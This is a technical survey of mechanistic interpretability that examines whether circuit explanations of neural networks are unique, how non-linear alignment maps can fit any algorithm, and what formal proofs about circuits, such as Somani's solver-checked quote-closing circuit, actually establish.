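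IIA measures causal abstraction. A program is a causal abstraction of a network if there is a map from the network's states to the program's variables such that intervening on the network and then applying the map gives the same result as applying the map and then making the corresponding intervention on the program. In the constructive version, each variable must also have a separate group of neurons. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) explains that this requirement matters because agreement under interventions does not by itself show where the network represents each variable.

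### Searching small networks exhaustively

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether tests of this kind single out one explanation. They used networks small enough that they could check every candidate explanation. The network in their first example computed XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each.

They searched the network in two ways. Starting from circuits, they ran every subnetwork with everything else removed and kept the ones that made no errors. For each of these, they listed every logic-gate reading of its neurons that fit the activations. Starting from algorithms, they took two candidate programs, tried every assignment of the programs' variables to groups of neurons, and kept the assignments with an IIA of 1.

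The search from circuits found 85 error-free circuits, with an average of 536 interpretations each. The search from algorithms found 159 perfect alignments, including some for each program. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations per network rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search from circuits and from 8 to 3,700 in the search from algorithms. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one perfect alignment. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the counts, but only up to four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

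The counts from the circuit search probably exaggerate non-uniqueness. In one circuit that Méloux and colleagues list, the output neuron depends on two others, u and v, and its output can be interpreted as "not u" or as "v and not u". These interpretations differ only when u and v are both 0, which happens on none of the four inputs. An interchange could create that combination by taking u from the input (1, 0) and v from (1, 1), and so could rule out at least one of the interpretations. The 159 alignments are stronger evidence of non-uniqueness because they had already passed every interchange of a single variable.

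### Different circuits for the same task in GPT-2

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* extends the question to a language model. The researchers searched GPT-2 small for an IOI circuit that works with all other edges set to zero, then searched again with a penalty for reusing edges from the circuits already found. One pair of circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges, each about 4% of the graph. Both chose the right name on every prompt in a dataset limited to those the full model gets right. They shared 96 edges, or 4.1% of their union.

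This overlap is larger than the roughly 46 edges that two random sets of these sizes would share, although *All Circuits Lead to Rome* describes it as close to chance. The circuits also had 64% of their nodes in common, so they mostly connect the same components in different ways. Makou and colleagues' copying circuits showed that different edges can carry the same computation.

The researchers then compared 20 circuits, which had 929 edges on average. Only 11 edges appeared in all 20, but those 11 alone chose the right name more than 90% of the time. Three of them form a single path that chose the right name on 86.7% of prompts. It runs from the input through the first MLP to the value of one attention head, then to the output. That head is one of Wang and colleagues' negative name movers, which lower the logit of a name. With no edges into its query or key, the head's attention cannot depend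 on the prompt's words, so it probably treats every position alike and lowers the repeated name's logit twice as much as the other name's. This would be enough to choose between two names, though it is much simpler than the mechanism Wang and colleagues describe.

The researchers give two reasons for rejecting the 11 shared edges as a common core. First, removing any single edge of the three-edge path from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher. Removing any two lowered it to about 31%, which is hard to explain, since removing one already breaks the path. Second, they found accurate circuits without any of the three edges when they searched separately on prompts that name the recipient first and prompts that name the giver first. However, when all the prompts use the same order, the right name is always in the same place, so a circuit could succeed by position alone.

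How much the circuits vary also depends on the output projection. Using a different search method, the researchers found that the least similar pair overlapped by 6.4% when circuits were trained only to choose the right name, and by 34.0% when they were trained to match the model's whole distribution. For completing Python documentation, the figures were 10.9% and 34.4%. The stricter standard of sameness therefore left less room for alternatives, although it did not produce a single circuit.

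### Why there might always be many circuits

The same work gives a mathematical argument that several faithful circuits with little overlap should exist. It has four premises.

1. Ablating an edge removes one term from the residual stream's sum. (The proof leaves out normalisation.)
2. The readout is nearly linear in the edges. The effect of a circuit on the logits is the sum of its edges' separate effects, plus a small remainder.
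3. There are far more sets of edges than distinguishable sums. If we round the sums to a grid and there are more circuits than grid points, at least two circuits must land on the same point. With enough circuits per point, some pair will also have few edges in common.
4. The model's preferred token leads by a wide enough margin that the rounding and the remainder cannot change the decision.

The second premise is doubtful for these circuits. Suppose a path of three edges raises a logit by 1. Removing any one edge lowers the logit by 1, and so does removing all three, but adding up the separate effects predicts a drop of 3. A linear estimate works best for small changes to the full model, whereas these circuits leave out about 96% of its edges. The backup name movers are also known to violate linearity, because their contribution depends on whether the ordinary name movers are present.

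The third premise depends on how much output we compare. In the proof, each head or MLP supplies one edge, so GPT-2 small has 12 × 13 = 156. The number of possible circuits is largest at 78 edges, where it is about 6 × 10^45. If we read one number per prompt and rounding leaves 100 possible values for it, 22 prompts give 10^44 combinations. That is fewer than the number of circuits, so some circuits must match. With 23 prompts there are 10^46 combinations, and a match is no longer guaranteed. The graph in the experiments has about 32,500 edges, which allows about 10^1937 circuits of 1,000 edges and extends the guarantee to about 970 prompts. If we read the logits of all 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, the guarantee fails even for one prompt. Without the guarantee, a circuit may or may not be unique, and counting can't show which.

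A more basic problem is that the third premise doesn't by itself imply the conclusion. Two circuits on the same grid point agree with each other, but both could disagree with the model. To rule this out, the proof separately assumes that every circuit's logits stay close to the full model's. That assumption is already a strong form of faithfulness, and most small sets of edges would violate it. The experiments are therefore better evidence that GPT-2 small has several faithful IOI circuits than the theorem is.

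### Maps that fit any algorithm

Interchange tests have a further problem if researchers can choose the alignment freely. A network may spread a variable across many neurons, so researchers often transform a layer's activations into new coordinates, swap some of those coordinates between two inputs, and transform the result back. Geiger and colleagues' distributed alignment search trains a linear transformation to maximize IIA, but the definition of causal abstraction also allows nonlinear transformations.

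Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a restriction, almost any algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with almost any network that solves it. Their theorem assumes that the possible inputs are countable, that different inputs produce different activations in every layer, that some activation in each layer can produce each output, and that the network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order. The hidden activations then identify the input. A sufficiently flexible map can compute the algorithm's variables from them, and after an exchange it can choose activations that make the network produce the required output. The theorem doesn't apply to the two-neuron XOR network because the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) produce the same hidden activations.

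In experiments, the maps succeeded even on networks that couldn't do the task. Sutter and colleagues tested an IOI algorithm with one intermediate variable, which records the order of the names, on Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. A flexible non-linear map gave perfect IIA on models whose weights were still random. The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map gave nearly perfect IIA throughout training. A linear map came close to perfect IIA only once the model was fully trained. Much of the computation must therefore have taken place in the flexible map.

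One reply is that a useful map should work on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues trained maps on one set of names and tested them on another, IIA was low, so the maps had not learned a general way to find the variable. But the maps did generalise to new prompts with familiar names, so the result depends on how different the test inputs are from the training inputs.

Another reply is to allow only linear maps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) treats the problem as a question of which operations on the network may count as evidence for an algorithm. It reports no known case of a pretrained large language model encoding a causal variable non-linearly, although researchers have found non-linear codes in small recurrent networks. This gives the restriction some support, but researchers who search mainly with linear tools are unlikely to find exceptions. Sutter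 and colleagues found that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, so even a linear map may learn part of the task.

### Comparing sets of implementations

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) call two interpretations equivalent if the same networks implement both. This definition doesn't require choosing a single circuit or alignment. In the approximate version, they measure how far each implementation of one interpretation is from the nearest implementation of the other, and require the largest of these distances to be below a tolerance ε.

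The definition requires choosing a level of abstraction, which determines the intermediate variables an interpretation contains and the alignments that may connect them to a network. If the only step is "compute XOR", every network that computes XOR implements it, and the OR-AND and two-case programs are equivalent. If the interpretations include p, q, r and s, the programs can differ. At the other extreme, if an interpretation lists every activation in one network, only that network implements it. Sun and Toneva argue that a definition with no fixed level gives pathological results. We therefore can't say whether two models use the same mechanism until we specify the level of abstraction.

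They also propose a test that doesn't require knowing the interpretations. For each model, they make variants by changing components that seem not to matter for the task. They then check whether a model's activations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other model. They measure closeness by how well a linear map converts one set of activations into the other. If the two models share an interpretation, neither the variant nor the other model should be consistently closer, and the score is near 1. If each model is always closer to its own variant, the score is 0.

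To check the test, Sun and Toneva wrote six programs that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list, and two look for duplicates. They built 100 networks for each program, all at least 96% accurate. Networks for the same program had high scores. The average score was 0.43 between different sorting programs, but only 0.01 between sorting and duplicate-finding programs.

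On IOI, the average scores were 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, and 0.13 between them. This fits earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families. However, models in one family share training data and most of their design, which could make their activations similar whatever algorithm they use. Comparing two models from the same family that use different algorithms would be a better test.

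### A circuit or the circuit

Activation patching supports a claim that a circuit exists, but researchers often go on to call it "the circuit". Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on causal claims in interpretability, separate the two. For a class K of candidate circuits and a model M, the claims are:

- Existence: some circuit in K reproduces M's behaviour.
- Uniqueness: any two circuits in K that reproduce M's behaviour are equivalent.

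Finding one successful circuit proves that such a circuit exists, but proving that it is unique requires ruling out every alternative, and a graph with 32,500 edges has 2^32,500 subsets of edges. Proving that the circuit is minimal doesn't prove that it is unique, because two different circuits can both be minimal. Researchers can respond by narrowing K, counting more circuits as equivalent, or dropping the uniqueness claim.

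Narrowing K works only if there is reason to expect that K contains the true mechanism. Allowing only linear maps blocks the constructions in Sutter and colleagues' theorem, but it doesn't guarantee a single answer. Méloux and colleagues assigned variables directly to separate groups of neurons, with no transformation, and still found 159 perfect alignments in one network. They also found that preferring the simplest circuit still left more than one explanation.

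When researchers count more circuits as equivalent, they claim only what all the successful ones have in common. Joshi and colleagues use the term "equivalence class" for a set of hypotheses that the evidence cannot distinguish, and suggest that the class can be wider for some purposes than for others. Steering a model's behaviour may require finding only the group of dimensions that carries a concept, whereas editing one fact requires separating the individual elements. Reporting only what the circuits share is the most accurate way to describe results like the 20 IOI circuits, but researchers rarely know the whole class, and what its members share may be too little to explain the behaviour.

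Dropping the requirement that an explanation be unique is reasonable if an explanation is a tool. Méloux and colleagues point out that Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics describe different underlying entities but make the same predictions, and physicists use both. Several circuits could likewise be acceptable if each predicts the model's behaviour and lets people control it. Joshi and colleagues object that passing a test is evidence about new situations only if explanations that fail in those situations would also fail the test.

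The choice between the two programs for the XOR network depends on the intended use. Either program predicts the network's answers, but someone who plans to change h₁ needs the OR-AND program, because the two-case program has no variable that behaves like h₁. Two explanations can work equally well for every use tested so far and still predict different results for the next intervention, so anyone who claims they are interchangeable has to specify which inputs and interventions the claim covers.

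## A solver-checked circuit for closing quotation marks

Somani restates a claim about a quote-closing circuit in a model the size of GPT-2 small as four exact statements and proves each one over 1,280 prompts. The paper also describes earlier failed attempts, which explain the final choice of circuit, domain and model.

### The four properties

The circuit C, declared domain D, reference program P and projected decision d_T are as before, and C∖e is the circuit without edge e.

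| Property | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | d_T(C, x) = P(x) for every x in D | The circuit always picks the program's mark |
| Invariance | d_T(C, x) = d_T(C, x′) for all x and x′ in D with R(x, x′) | Changes declared irrelevant never alter the choice |
| Edge necessity | For every edge e in C, some x in D has d_T(C, x) ≠ d_T(C∖e, x) | Deleting any edge alters the choice on at least one prompt |
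| Robustness | G_T(r(x) + η) = G_T(r(x)) for every x in D and every η with entries between −ε and ε | Small changes to the final residual stream never alter the choice |

The researcher declares a relation R, such as "these prompts differ only in the words inside the string". r(x) is the circuit's final residual stream on prompt x, and G_T is the choice computed from r(x).

These four pieces of evidence are not independent. If the program ignores everything that R allows to vary, invariance follows from equivalence, because the circuit always agrees with the program. Edge necessity is a weak requirement because one prompt per edge is enough and the comparison is with the circuit, not the full model. Somani therefore does not claim that the circuit is the smallest possible.

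### How large a change the decision survives

Robustness covers infinitely many perturbations, yet checking it takes one division per prompt. If the model has no final normalisation, the logit of token t is a linear function of the final stream r:

ℓ_t(r) = u_t·r + b_t

Here u_t is the stored vector for t, and b_t is a constant. Suppose the circuit prefers token y to token t by a margin m = ℓ_y(r) − ℓ_t(r). Adding η to the stream changes this margin by (u_y − u_t)·η. If no entry of η can be larger than ε in either direction, the most damaging choice pushes every entry by the full ε in whichever direction favours t. The margin then falls by

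ε × ‖u_y − u_t‖₁

where the L1 norm, ‖·‖₁, is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. The decision survives every allowed perturbation exactly when m is larger than this loss. Dividing gives the certified radius, the size below which no perturbation can change the decision:

ρ(x) = m / ‖u_y − u_t‖₁

If the margin were 3 and the norm were 200, the radius would be 3/200 = 0.015. At ε = 0.01, the worst perturbation would lower the margin from 3 to 1. At ε = 0.015, it would produce a tie.

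When there are only two candidate tokens, the norm is the same for every prompt, so the radius is the logit difference in other units. Ignoring the constants b_t, doubling everything the circuit writes to the final stream would double the radius without changing any decision. A radius is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how large the stream's entries usually are. The radius also doesn't cover changes to the prompt or to earlier layers.

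### Trials on a small model

Somani began with a transformer trained to close quotation marks and to choose between square and curly closing brackets. It had about 8,000 parameters and a vocabulary of 32 tokens, and each task had 128 possible inputs. A three-edge quote circuit and a six-edge bracket circuit both passed all four checks with ε = 0.01.

This success depended on the training run. The model used BandNorm, a substitute for layer normalisation made of linear pieces, and Somani's robustness check worked only if a perturbation stayed within one piece. When Somani trained the same design again, the check returned "unknown" for both tasks, because on 64 of the 128 inputs for each task a perturbation of 0.001 could cross into another piece. The "unknown" reflected a limit of the proof method, and nobody had found a perturbation that changed a decision. Somani dealt with the limit by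 training a model without normalisation, which passed at every ε tested, up to 0.01.

Attention is also difficult for a solver, because it multiplies queries by keys and both vary. Somani avoided these products with program heads, in which a short fixed rule about token identities and positions determines where the head attends. Learned matrices still determine what the head reads and writes. Somani accepted a rule only if the resulting decisions were right on the whole domain. The rule did not have to match the original head's attention pattern, and the overlap between the two patterns ranged from 0.69 to 0.88.

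In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) had a language model write Python programs that imitate the attention patterns of heads in GPT-2 and two Llama-style models. The programs reached a median overlap of up to 70% with those patterns on simple stories. Replacing a quarter of the heads with programs raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by as little as 16%. These programs approximate what heads do across ordinary text, whereas Somani's have to give exact decisions on a narrow set of prompts, so success at one aim doesn't imply success at the other.

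After installing a program head in the small model, Somani retrained the model to restore its performance. It recovered almost perfectly but bypassed the program. Somani then penalised the model for doing well with each program head removed, and the model shifted the work to a different, later head. In the third attempt, Somani removed the program heads both singly and together during training, and replaced the later head with a program too. This was the first attempt in which the circuits passed all four checks without any learned attention pattern.

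### An explanation that the solver refuted

When a circuit is impractical to encode for a solver, Somani trains a small stand-in network to reproduce the circuit's decisions and compares the two on a bounded set of inputs. The solver then searches for an input on which a proposed program and the stand-in give different outputs.

For a bracket-counting circuit, the solver proved that a compact program agreed with the stand-in on every input. For a quote-tracking circuit, the proposed program matched every example in the dataset, but the solver found a three-token counterexample: an exclamation mark, a double quotation mark and another exclamation mark. The program gave the double quotation mark, while the circuit and the stand-in gave the single one. Somani searched a family of programs built from parts such as counters, switches and small state machines, and none matched the circuit on the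 whole domain, though a program outside that family might.

A person would give the same answer as the program here, since the only quotation mark in the input is double. The counterexample therefore refutes the program as a description of this circuit, but not as a way of closing quotation marks. Such an input is unlikely in real code, so the circuit's error may not matter in practice. But someone who checked only whether the program's answers were correct would have kept it and never learned that the circuit does something else.

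### Circuits that were almost exact

For the larger experiments, Somani trained a new model with GPT-2 small's size and tokenizer. It uses sparsemax, which can give positions an attention weight of exactly zero, and an MLP activation function made of two straight lines. Somani then removed all 25 normalisation layers through further training. Baroni, Heimersheim and colleagues (2025) had already shown that removing these layers from ordinary GPT-2 models raises the loss only slightly, by 0.03 for the largest model.

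In Somani's model, removing normalisation raised the loss by only 0.0087 compared with a version that already had the other changes. Compared with a standard model that Somani trained in the same way, the loss rose from 3.134 to 3.206, or about 7% in perplexity. The changes are modest for a language model, but they mean that even the starting point for the later proof was not OpenAI's GPT-2.

Somani then searched this model for circuits and tested them on prompts not used in the search. A pilot set of 128 prompts contained only 16 unique templates. With no failures in 128 independent cases, we could be 95% confident that the failure rate was at most 2.3%, but with 16 cases that limit rises to 17%.

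In later rounds, Somani fixed the rules in advance and generated the prompts without using the model's outputs. Once Somani had seen the results on a test set, he could not use it as a test again. This restriction avoids the overfitting to reused test data that *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) describes.

On two fresh tests, bracket circuits got 247 and then 255 of 256 prompts right. Because the circuits kept coming close without being exact, Somani changed the selection rule for the last round to pick the circuit with the largest margin on its worst prompt. Having the fewest edges, previously the main criterion, was now used only to break ties.

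The bracket circuit then made no errors, but it kept all 144 attention heads, so it hardly localised the behaviour. The quote circuit had 17 edges and failed on one of 512 prompts. That result limits the failure rate to about 0.9% with 95% confidence, which would please most experimenters, but Somani had required a perfect score and stopped the search there.

### A circuit built to be proved

Somani built an exact sparse circuit instead of continuing to search for one. The declared domain was all 1,280 prompts from the last round, including the test prompts. Somani fixed the list, recorded hashes of it (short codes that reveal any later change), and made no claim about the circuit's performance on new prompts.

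The construction had four steps.

1. Replace selected attention heads with program heads.
2. Freeze every other parameter in the model and record its hash.
3. Train only the matrices through which the program heads read from the residual stream and write to it.
4. Extract a circuit from the result and check the four properties.

Freezing the other parameters prevents the model from learning to bypass the program, as the small one had. If L stands for removing the program heads, then

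L(model after training)(x) = L(model before training)(x) for every x

because removing the heads also removes everything that the training changed. Any route around the program must therefore have been there before the training began.

The resulting circuit is a single path with three edges, running from the token embeddings to the first MLP, then to one program head, and then to the logits. Its decisions match the reference program on all 1,280 prompts, and the invariance check succeeds on all of them too. The smallest certified radius is 0.01515, about one and a half times the required 0.01. Deleting any one of the edges changes the decision on 640 prompts, as we would expect if the domain is evenly split between the two marks and a broken path always gives the same answer. Because the circuit is a single path, showing that each edge is necessary adds almost nothing to showing that the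 circuit matches the reference program.

The whole check took 67 seconds, and the solver's part was too short to measure. For any one prompt, we know which positions the program attends to and which of its two lines each MLP neuron is on, so the circuit reduces to an exact fraction for each mark. Proving equivalence then means comparing two fractions 1,280 times. Running the circuit on every prompt would settle the same question, as Somani acknowledges for finite domains of this kind. The proof also avoids rounding error, in the exact version of the circuit that Somani exported for checking, and adds a guarantee about every small perturbation of the final stream. That guarantee comes from the division derived earlier, so it requires no search either.

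Somani's circuit resembles the quote-closing circuit that Gao and colleagues found in their sparse model, which also runs from the first MLP to a later head. This makes Somani's circuit a plausible picture of how a transformer might do the task. But Gao and colleagues' model learned queries and keys that locate the quotation mark, while Somani's circuit uses the installed rule to locate it. The rule reads the tokens directly, through a connection that isn't included in the count of three edges.

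Once the rule has located the opening mark, the trained matrices only have to use the first MLP's output to distinguish a few kinds of token. This may be so easy that an MLP with random weights would work too. The proof doesn't show whether it would, so repeating the construction with a random first MLP would be a useful control. If that version also passed all four checks, the theorem would show very little about what the model had learned.

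Somani contrasts the quote circuit's three edges with the 144 heads of the exact bracket circuit, since both tasks involve finding an opener and copying its type. The contrast mostly reflects the difference between building a circuit and finding one, because Somani built the quote circuit but extracted the bracket circuit from the model. The quote circuit that Somani did extract had 17 edges and was not exact.

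### Another route to the right mark

Somani then checked whether the full model depended on the two selected heads. With both removed, the model still chose the right mark on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts (98%), so it can do without them on nearly all of the domain. The heads are necessary to the circuit, however, where deleting just one edge can change 640 decisions.

The IOI circuit also has this kind of redundancy. According to *Conditional Co-Ablation*, removing the three name movers changes the logit difference by only 0.28, from an original 2.57. Removing them together with the eight backup heads does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects.

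Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that much of the compensation that seems to come from backups switching on when the main heads fail was there all along. Suppose a head adds 5 to a margin, a later neuron that responds to the head subtracts 2, and everything else adds 1. The margin is 4. Removing the head also removes the neuron's subtraction, which leaves a margin of 1. The margin drops by only 3 even though the head contributed 5 and no backup switched on.

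To test this account, Ahmad and colleagues gave four models true and false statements to judge, and gradually varied the signal in the one or two neurons that mattered most. They measured how 81 later neurons and other small units responded. The contributions of 68 changed roughly linearly with the signal, as they would if the response were always present, and 52 of those 68 worked against the signal. The evidence is thinner for other tasks, though seven of the ten IOI heads they could test behaved the same way.

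Released opposition alone cannot explain Somani's result. Once the two heads are removed, a neuron that responds only to them has no information about the open quotation mark. The model still distinguishes single from double marks on 98% of prompts, so some other route must carry that information. The audit counts decisions but doesn't measure margins, so it doesn't show how much the intact model relies on that route. The two heads might supply most of the logit difference or very little of it.

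In the essay *The Endgame for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Somani had expected proofs to expose such routes: "If a bypass exists, formal search will find a concrete counterexample." Here an ordinary ablation found the bypass, and the proofs succeeded despite it. The formulas for all four properties describe only the circuit, not the full model, so no bypass in the model could be a counterexample to them. A solver could have found this one if Somani had used it to try to prove that the model chooses the wrong mark on every prompt when the heads are missing, a statement with 1,256 counterexamples. The essay also says that verification should establish sufficiency and not uniqueness, which better describes what the quote-closing proof achieves.

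### Whether the domain was fitted to the result

After a circuit failed a test, Somani added the test prompts to the declared domain, and the next circuit scored 100% on that domain. This order of events makes it look as though Somani changed the goal after missing it.

Somani fitted the circuit to the prompts, which is the reverse of what the complaint alleges. Fitting the domain to the result would have meant leaving out prompts that caused trouble. Somani generated the prompts without looking at the model's outputs and kept all of them, including the one that the 17-edge circuit had missed. Somani changed the circuit instead, using the same 1,280 prompts that appear in the theorem to choose the programs, train the matrices and extract the final circuit.

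Because the circuit was fitted to its domain, its perfect score is not evidence about any other prompt. The earlier score of 511 out of 512 came from a different circuit, one that had not been fitted to the test, so it is better evidence of generalisation, but only for that circuit. Fitting doesn't make the theorem false or circular, since an engineer may build a part to a specification and then prove that the part meets it.

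Somani openly describes the verified object as "a calibrated artifact, not the unmodified model", and makes no claim about performance on new prompts, equivalence over the full vocabulary or the absence of other routes. The paper also keeps a solver counterexample from outside the domain to mark where the claim ends. Stating these limits is a good answer to a charge of overclaiming, but it means the theorem is only about a circuit with an installed attention rule, choosing between two tokens on a fixed list of prompts, with the rest of the model set to zero.

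Two small experiments could extend this result. If the finished circuit made no errors on 3,000 new prompts drawn at random from the same templates, its failure rate on such prompts would be at most about 0.1%, with 95% confidence. That test would still cover only the constructed circuit. To test the trained model, a researcher could swap the outputs of the original attention heads, which the programs later replaced, between a single-quoted and a double-quoted prompt. If the model's choice usually followed the swapped outputs, the heads would be determining that choice in the intact model despite the other route. If it usually didn't, the three-edge circuit would still be a working mechanism for closing quotation marks, but the model would mainly use a different one.

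## Other theorems that can be proved about circuits

Somani's theorem covers a fixed list of prompts and one ablation. Other researchers have proved that a circuit agrees with its model on infinitely many inputs or under infinitely many ablations, that a model reaches a certain accuracy, and that the search for a circuit gives a stable result. People might call any of these a guarantee about a circuit, but none implies another.

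### Agreement over a region of inputs

Hadad and colleagues work with small image networks. In their experiments, the first theorem has the form

|C_k(z) − M_k(z)| ≤ δ for every image z within ε of a chosen image

Here C_k and M_k are the logits that the circuit and the full model give to the correct class, k. An image is within ε of another if no pixel differs by more than ε. The circuit runs with everything outside it set to zero.

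The solver they use checks one network at a time, so they place a copy of the circuit beside the full model in a single network and feed both the same image. With ten classes, the combined network has twenty outputs, ten from each half. The solver then searches the region for an image on which the two logits for class k differ by more than δ.

The search for a circuit starts with the whole network and works from the last layer to the first, trying to remove each component once. The ordinary version removes a component if the circuit still matches the model on the chosen images, while the proved version removes it only if the solver certifies the match across the whole region. Each circuit is for three images, all of the same class if the task has classes.

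| Dataset | Parts in the network | Ordinary circuit: size | Ordinary circuit: robust | Proved circuit: size | Proved circuit: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 34 neurons | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 612 s |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 72 filters | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 2,971 s |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 48 filters | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 991 s |
| TaxiNet (runway images) | 8 filters | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 180 s |

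The ordinary search took about 0.3 seconds or less. The proved circuits were all robust, but they had to be, because the search accepts only circuits that the solver has certified. The failure rate of the ordinary circuits is more informative. On MNIST, with ε = 0.01 and δ = 2, about four in five matched the model on the three images but differed from it by more than 2 logits on some nearly identical image.

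How fragile the ordinary MNIST circuits look depends on how closely their outputs must match the model's. When Hadad and colleagues instead required the correct class to keep half its original lead over the runner-up, 73% of these circuits passed. When they required all ten logits to stay within 4 of the model's, only 6% did. The proved circuits averaged 12 neurons under the first standard and 28 under the second, compared with 16 in the main experiment. A proof that a circuit is robust therefore doesn't determine how much of the network belongs to the circuit.

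The main theorem also allows the circuit and the model to predict different classes. It limits the change in the correct class's logit, but another class's logit could rise above it.

### Agreement under every reachable ablation

The same group's second theorem keeps the image fixed and varies the ablation:

|C_k(x | a) − M_k(x)| ≤ δ for every a that the model can reach within ε of x

Here, a is a full set of activations for the components outside the circuit, and the model must produce that set on some image within ε of x. To check this, the researchers run the full model on a second image, z, and copy its activations into the components outside the circuit, while the circuit itself runs on x. The solver searches over every allowed z.

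The new test addresses the problem that a circuit can pass under one ablation and fail under another. On MNIST, 58.0% of circuits found with zero ablation and 55.7% of those found with mean ablation passed it. On the other three datasets, pass rates ranged from 33% to 63%.

The guarantee is narrower than "robust to ablation" suggests, because the replacement activations come from images almost identical to x and so keep most of the information about x. If ε were 0, the replacements would equal the usual activations, and a circuit with no components would pass. Consistent with this, the proved MNIST circuits grow with ε, averaging 11.3 neurons at ε = 0.005, 17.0 at 0.01 and 23.2 at 0.05. Drawing z from images of other digits would be a harder test, and closer to the resample ablation used for language models.

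### Four meanings of "minimal"

Hadad and colleagues also separate four claims that researchers might make by calling a circuit minimal. Their example is a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and six nodes:

- v₁ = x₂
- v₂ = v₃ = x₁
- v₄ = v₅ = x₁ XOR x₂
- v₆ = x₂ XOR x₂ = 0

The network XORs all six values. Two equal values cancel, so v₂ cancels v₃, v₄ cancels v₅, and the output is x₂. Removing a node sets it to 0, and a circuit counts as faithful if it outputs x₂ on all four inputs.

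| Kind of minimality | Requirement, besides being faithful | Example | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some one component breaks the circuit | All six nodes | v₆ is useless |
| Locally minimal | Removing any one component breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ | v₂ and v₃ can go together |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | v₂, v₄ | A different circuit is smaller |
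| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer components | v₁ | Another circuit of the same size |

The paper's example of a quasi-minimal circuit, v₁ to v₅, is also locally minimal, because removing any one of its nodes breaks it. The last two circuits in the table are both subset-minimal but share no nodes.

Stronger claims usually take more checks. In a network with n components, a binary search finds a quasi-minimal circuit in about log n checks, while finding a locally minimal one by repeated passes can take about n². Neither method guarantees subset-minimality, because neither tests every group of components.

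A single pass through the components is enough to find a subset-minimal circuit if the test of faithfulness is monotonic, meaning that adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. Suppose the final circuit C contained a smaller faithful circuit, C′. Some component would then be in C but not in C′. When the search tried removing this component, the rest of the circuit still included all of C′, so by monotonicity it was faithful. The search would therefore have removed the component, so it could not be in C.

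The test in the XOR example is not monotonic, since v₁ passes alone but fails when v₂ is added. Ordinary ablation tests can fail in the same way whenever two components cancel. Hadad and colleagues prove that a test is monotonic if it meets three conditions:

1. The circuit must match the model on every input in a region, under every ablation reachable from a second region.
2. The second region contains the first.
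3. Any reachable activations of some components can occur together with any reachable activations of the others.

Under these conditions, adding a component to the circuit only replaces an arbitrary reachable value with the component's real one, a case the test has already covered. The third condition is hard to meet. In the two-neuron XOR network discussed earlier, h₁ is 2 only when h₂ is 1, so h₁ = 2 and h₂ = 0 never occur together. Neurons that respond to the same parts of an image will often be linked in this way.

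A monotonic test also helps find the smallest faithful circuit. A blocking set is a set of components whose removal from the full model breaks faithfulness. Every faithful circuit must contain at least one member of each blocking set, and the smallest collection that does so is a cardinally minimal circuit. Listing only some of the blocking sets gives a lower bound on that circuit's size. For the 34-neuron MNIST network, the researchers checked the 6,579 sets of up to three neurons. In some runs, the circuit from the single pass matched this bound, which proves that no smaller faithful circuit exists if the test is monotonic.

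### A guaranteed level of accuracy

An earlier line of work proves something about the whole model and uses the circuit explanation to shorten the proof. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained small transformers to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each model had one attention head and no MLP. The theorem has the form

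average accuracy over all 64⁴ sequences ≥ b

There are about 16.8 million sequences, all equally likely. To obtain b, the researchers wrote programs that calculate a number from a model's weights, and proved that for any model with the same architecture, this number never exceeds the model's true accuracy. They estimated a proof's length by counting the arithmetic operations in the calculation. They tried 102 such proof strategies on models from 151 random seeds, whose true accuracy averaged 99.92%.

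In these models, the head gives a number n about 3.4 times as much attention as n − 1, then copies whatever it attends to. One strategy uses this structure to check only sequences with at most three distinct numbers: the largest, the last and one other. For (5, 9, 2, 7), these include (5, 9, 5, 7) and (2, 9, 2, 7). Because attention has a convexity property, a model that is right on all the simpler sequences built from a given sequence is also right on that sequence.

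Shorter proofs have to group more cases together and assume the worst about each group. Suppose one quantity is 10 when y is 0 and 0 when y is 1, while another is 0 when y is 0 and 10 when y is 1. Their sum is always 10, but adding their separate minimums gives 0. Researchers who know that the second quantity depends mainly on y can move the part that depends on y into the first quantity before taking minimums, which recovers most of the loss. The table shows how much this trick helped.

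| Proof strategy | Operations | Average proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Use only the simpler sequences | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Group further, with the trick | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Group further, without the trick | 2 million | 34.9% |

The last two proofs are about equally long, so their bounds differ because one uses more knowledge of the mechanism. In another comparison, the researchers approximated the attention scores by the single pattern "attend to larger numbers". The more closely a model followed this pattern, the tighter the bound tended to be.

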